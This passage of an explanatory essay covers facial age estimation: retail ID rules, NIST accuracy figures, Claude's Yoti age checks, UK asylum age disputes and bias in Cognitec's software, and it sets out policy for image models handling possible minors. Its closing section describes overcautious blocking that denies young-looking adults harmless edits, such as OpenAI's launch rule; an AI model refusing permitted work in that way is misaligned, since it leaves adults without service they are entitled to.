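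The chance that a person is under 18 also depends on the setting. In a photograph of a school classroom, people under 18 are much more common than the calculation assumes. If they are ten times as common relative to adults, the chance that a person with an estimated age of 21 is under 18 rises from 29% to 80%. If they are a tenth as common, as they might be at an accountants' conference, it falls to 4%.

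### Asking for proof when someone looks young

British shops have used a margin like this for years. Southwark Council's *Age verification policy 2022* (2024) describes a "Challenge 25" policy, under which staff ask customers who look under 25 to prove their age and refuse the sale if they can't. The legal age for buying alcohol is 18, so the margin is seven years. The London council notes that the law leaves the details to the shop. The rules are stricter in Scotland, where the alcohol licence conditions in *Schedule 3 Premises licences* (2012) require sellers to take steps to establish a customer's age if it appears that the customer may be under 25.

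In both cases, looking young gives the seller a reason to check a document that proves the customer's age, which appearance alone can't do. The check delays a 24-year-old, or a 35-year-old who looks young, by a few seconds.

A similar American rule on tobacco depends on the buyer's actual age rather than how old they look. The US tobacco regulator, the FDA, explains on its *Tobacco 21* page that since 30 September 2024 retailers have had to check photo ID for any buyer under 30, although the legal age is 21. It tells retailers to check "regardless of appearance" because research shows that they find it hard to judge age by sight. A seller who doesn't ask a 28-year-old for ID because he looks 40 has broken the rule, even though the buyer is old enough. In practice, a seller can safely skip the check only for customers who are obviously much older than 30.

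Software can apply the same kind of margin. NIST measures how often algorithms place people under 18 at 25 or over, which would let them pass a Challenge 25 check. According to Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case*, the best algorithm in November 2026 did this for 0.2% of males and 0.3% of females in airport photographs. A model with a standard deviation of 5.4 years would place about 5% of 16-year-olds at 25 or over. But only one of 61 specialised algorithms kept the rate below 1% for both sexes, every type of photograph and both the British and American drinking ages.

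Anthropic limits its consumer chatbot, Claude, to adults. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables an account when it detects signs that a minor may be using it. The user can recover the account by passing an age check run by Yoti, using an identity document, Yoti's digital ID app or a selfie from which Yoti estimates their age.

The selfie option reverses the logic of Challenge 25 by accepting looking old enough as proof of age, so a 17-year-old who looks 30 could pass. This risk is reasonable for access to a chatbot, and the option spares adults from handing over a passport, but the risk depends heavily on how far above 18 the threshold is set. Biometric Update reports that, on Yoti's own test images, raising the threshold from 21 to 25 reduced the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who passed from 1.10% to 0.04%. Anthropic does not say which threshold it uses.

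A model can't verify the age of a stranger in a photograph, because she isn't there to show proof. If she looks as if she may be under 18, the model has to be careful, even though she may be an adult.

### Disputed ages of young asylum seekers

Many young asylum seekers also have no proof of their age. When someone arrives in the UK without documents and claims to be a child, immigration officers who doubt the claim judge the person's appearance and demeanour. The Home Office's *Assessing age* (2025) requires two officers to conclude independently that these "very strongly" suggest the person is significantly over 18 before treating them as an adult. If the officers are unsure, they treat the person as a child while others, often social workers, investigate further.

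The second part of this policy resembles Challenge 25, because doubt leads to a better check. Under the first part, a person's apparent age becomes their official age. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that a child whom officers judge to be an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention and loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult at the asylum interview. The child has no right of appeal, only judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful.

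Officers assessing migrants' ages in the UK often mistake children for adults. Between July and December 2025 they judged 1,885 people to be adults, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. Later assessments found that 326 of them, or 17%, were children, and another 377 cases were still undecided. If all of those were children, the share would be 37%. The 17% figure could also be too low because some of the 1,885 never had a full assessment.

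Jha cites a 2023–24 sample from the official inspector of borders and immigration, in which local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults and found that 22 were children. But doubtful cases are more likely to reach a local authority, so this doesn't mean that officers are wrong three-quarters of the time when they treat someone as an adult.

In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in the case of an asylum seeker whom officers had judged to be an adult by his appearance. Fuller assessments eventually found that he was under 18, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. Jha explains that the court said people should challenge wrong decisions individually.

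The UK government also wants to use software to help assess age. In 2025 a minister told Parliament that facial age estimation could be part of the system "over the course of 2026". The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide from May, says that officers are not yet using the technology, that testing will continue throughout 2026 and that the department now aims to introduce it at the border in 2027. Officers would still make every decision and would use the estimate to check their own judgement. According to the guide, even the best systems have an error of about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18.

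Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit group of investigative journalists, analysed NIST's results for Cognitec, the German company that will supply the software. In photographs taken at borders, Cognitec's program estimated that more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds were 18 or over. In better photographs from immigration offices, the figure was more than a third. Across all the photographs, the program estimated that more than half of West African 16-year-olds were 18 or over, compared with fewer than a quarter of Eastern European 16-year-olds. In 2025, UK officials questioned the ages of more sub-Saharan Africans than of any other group.

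A higher threshold would reduce errors for both groups, but unequally. Lighthouse Reports found that a West African 16-year-old was just over twice as likely as an Eastern European one to count as an adult at a threshold of 18, and more than ten times as likely at a threshold of 24. The gap widens because the higher threshold removes nearly all the errors for Eastern Europeans, whose estimated ages were lower to begin with, but leaves more of the errors for West Africans.

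Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls for the government to scrap the plan, and 61 other groups joined Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Foxglove in asking the government to halt it. The groups fear that officers will come to defer to the estimate, despite what the guide says about human judgement. The Home Office replies that when a case is uncertain, officers will always treat the person as a child until a further assessment.

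The Home Office is right that officers working alone make many mistakes, so the fair comparison is between officers with the software and officers without it. The software would be safest if officers used it only to question a judgment that someone is an adult. If two officers think that someone is an adult and the program estimates the person's age as 19, they should refer the case to social workers. If it estimates 27, they should not treat that as further evidence of adulthood, because the program overestimates the ages of many of the children it is supposed to help. The guide does not restrict the software in this way.

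### Why looking adult never permits sexual content

The same one-way rule suits models that describe or edit photographs. A model following it takes care when a person looks young, but does not treat an adult appearance as proof that the person is an adult.

The two possible mistakes have very different costs. If a model wrongly treats an adult as a minor, it may refuse a harmless request. If it wrongly treats a minor as an adult, it may produce a sexual image of a child. Let the first mistake cost *c* and the second do harm *h*, and let *p* be the chance that the person is under 18. By the same reasoning as for hedged answers, caution is better when

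p > c / (c + h)

If failing to be cautious with a minor does 100 times as much harm as being needlessly cautious with an adult, the model should be cautious whenever the chance that the person is under eighteen is above about 1%. By the earlier calculation, that means being cautious with anyone whose age it estimates at below about 31. If the harm is 1,000 times as great, the cutoff rises to about 35.

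A model never needs to decide that a real person looks old enough for sexual content, because looking like an adult doesn't show consent. Nobody mistakes a woman of 70 for a child, but she may not have agreed to have her photograph sexualised. OpenAI's image rules aim to prevent non-consensual intimate images of anyone.

When a request could endanger a child, the model should go by the younger of the ages the evidence suggests. If a caption gives a girl's age as 16 and she looks 25, the model should treat her as 16. If a user says a woman is 22 and she looks 14, the model should treat her as a child, since the user may be lying. Likewise, a school uniform should make the model more careful, but a wedding dress or a glass of wine should not make it less careful.

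None of this applies to a request for a plain description. A blind user who asks what is in a family photograph poses no danger to the teenagers in it, so the model can describe them as it would anyone else.

### What to write near the line

From a face alone, a model can't reliably distinguish a teenager who looks old from an adult who looks young. It can describe the two differently only if the picture or the user provides other evidence of age.

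| Person | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A clear child | "A boy of about five is flying a kite." | "A person who may be a child is flying a kite." |
| A possible teenager | "A young person, who looks to be in their late teens or early twenties, is sitting on a wall." | "A woman over 18 is sitting on a wall." |
| A young-looking adult whose age is in the caption | "A woman, 26 according to the caption, is receiving a medal." | "A teenage girl is receiving a medal." |

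A description of the five-year-old needs to hedge only the age in years. For the possible teenager, "young person" avoids a choice between "woman" and "girl". The caption's age is good enough for the medal winner, because a description of a prize-giving doesn't depend on whether she is really 26.

If a user asks "Is she over 18?", a model should answer "I can't tell from a photograph, but she looks to be in her late teens or early twenties." It should not answer "Yes", even if she probably is, because the user could treat that as permission. When software blocks an edit, the explanation should be "Someone in this photograph may be under 18" rather than "This is a child", because the first wording is still true if the person is a 25-year-old who looks 17, and she is less likely to find it insulting.

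### The cost to adults who look young

A cautious model will treat some young-looking adults as possible minors, and their number rises quickly as the safety margin above 18 widens. If a model applies this treatment to everyone it places below 25, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5.4 years, it will include 71% of 22-year-olds and 18% of 30-year-olds. Some groups may also be affected more than others. A model that underestimated Asian people's ages more than other people's, as the APPA-REAL observers did, would block more of their requests.

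One obvious remedy is to let adults prove their age, which requires them to hand over personal information. In 2026 Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect identity documents and face data when it asks users to verify their age or identity. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, a summary of one Reddit discussion described users as overwhelmingly opposed.

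Proof of age also works better for accounts than for photographs. Suppose a 25-year-old woman has shown ChatGPT her passport, then uploads a selfie in which she looks 17 and asks for an edit. To rely on the passport, the software would need face recognition to confirm that the selfie shows her. If she uploads a picture of a young-looking friend instead, her passport doesn't show the friend's age.

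Restricting fewer kinds of requests would reduce the burden on adults who look young. OpenAI's rule at launch stopped such an adult from making any edit to her own photograph, even to brighten it or remove a stranger from the background. A rule that blocked only edits to her body or clothing would affect her far less often, but it would protect minors somewhat less, since people can misuse other edits too.
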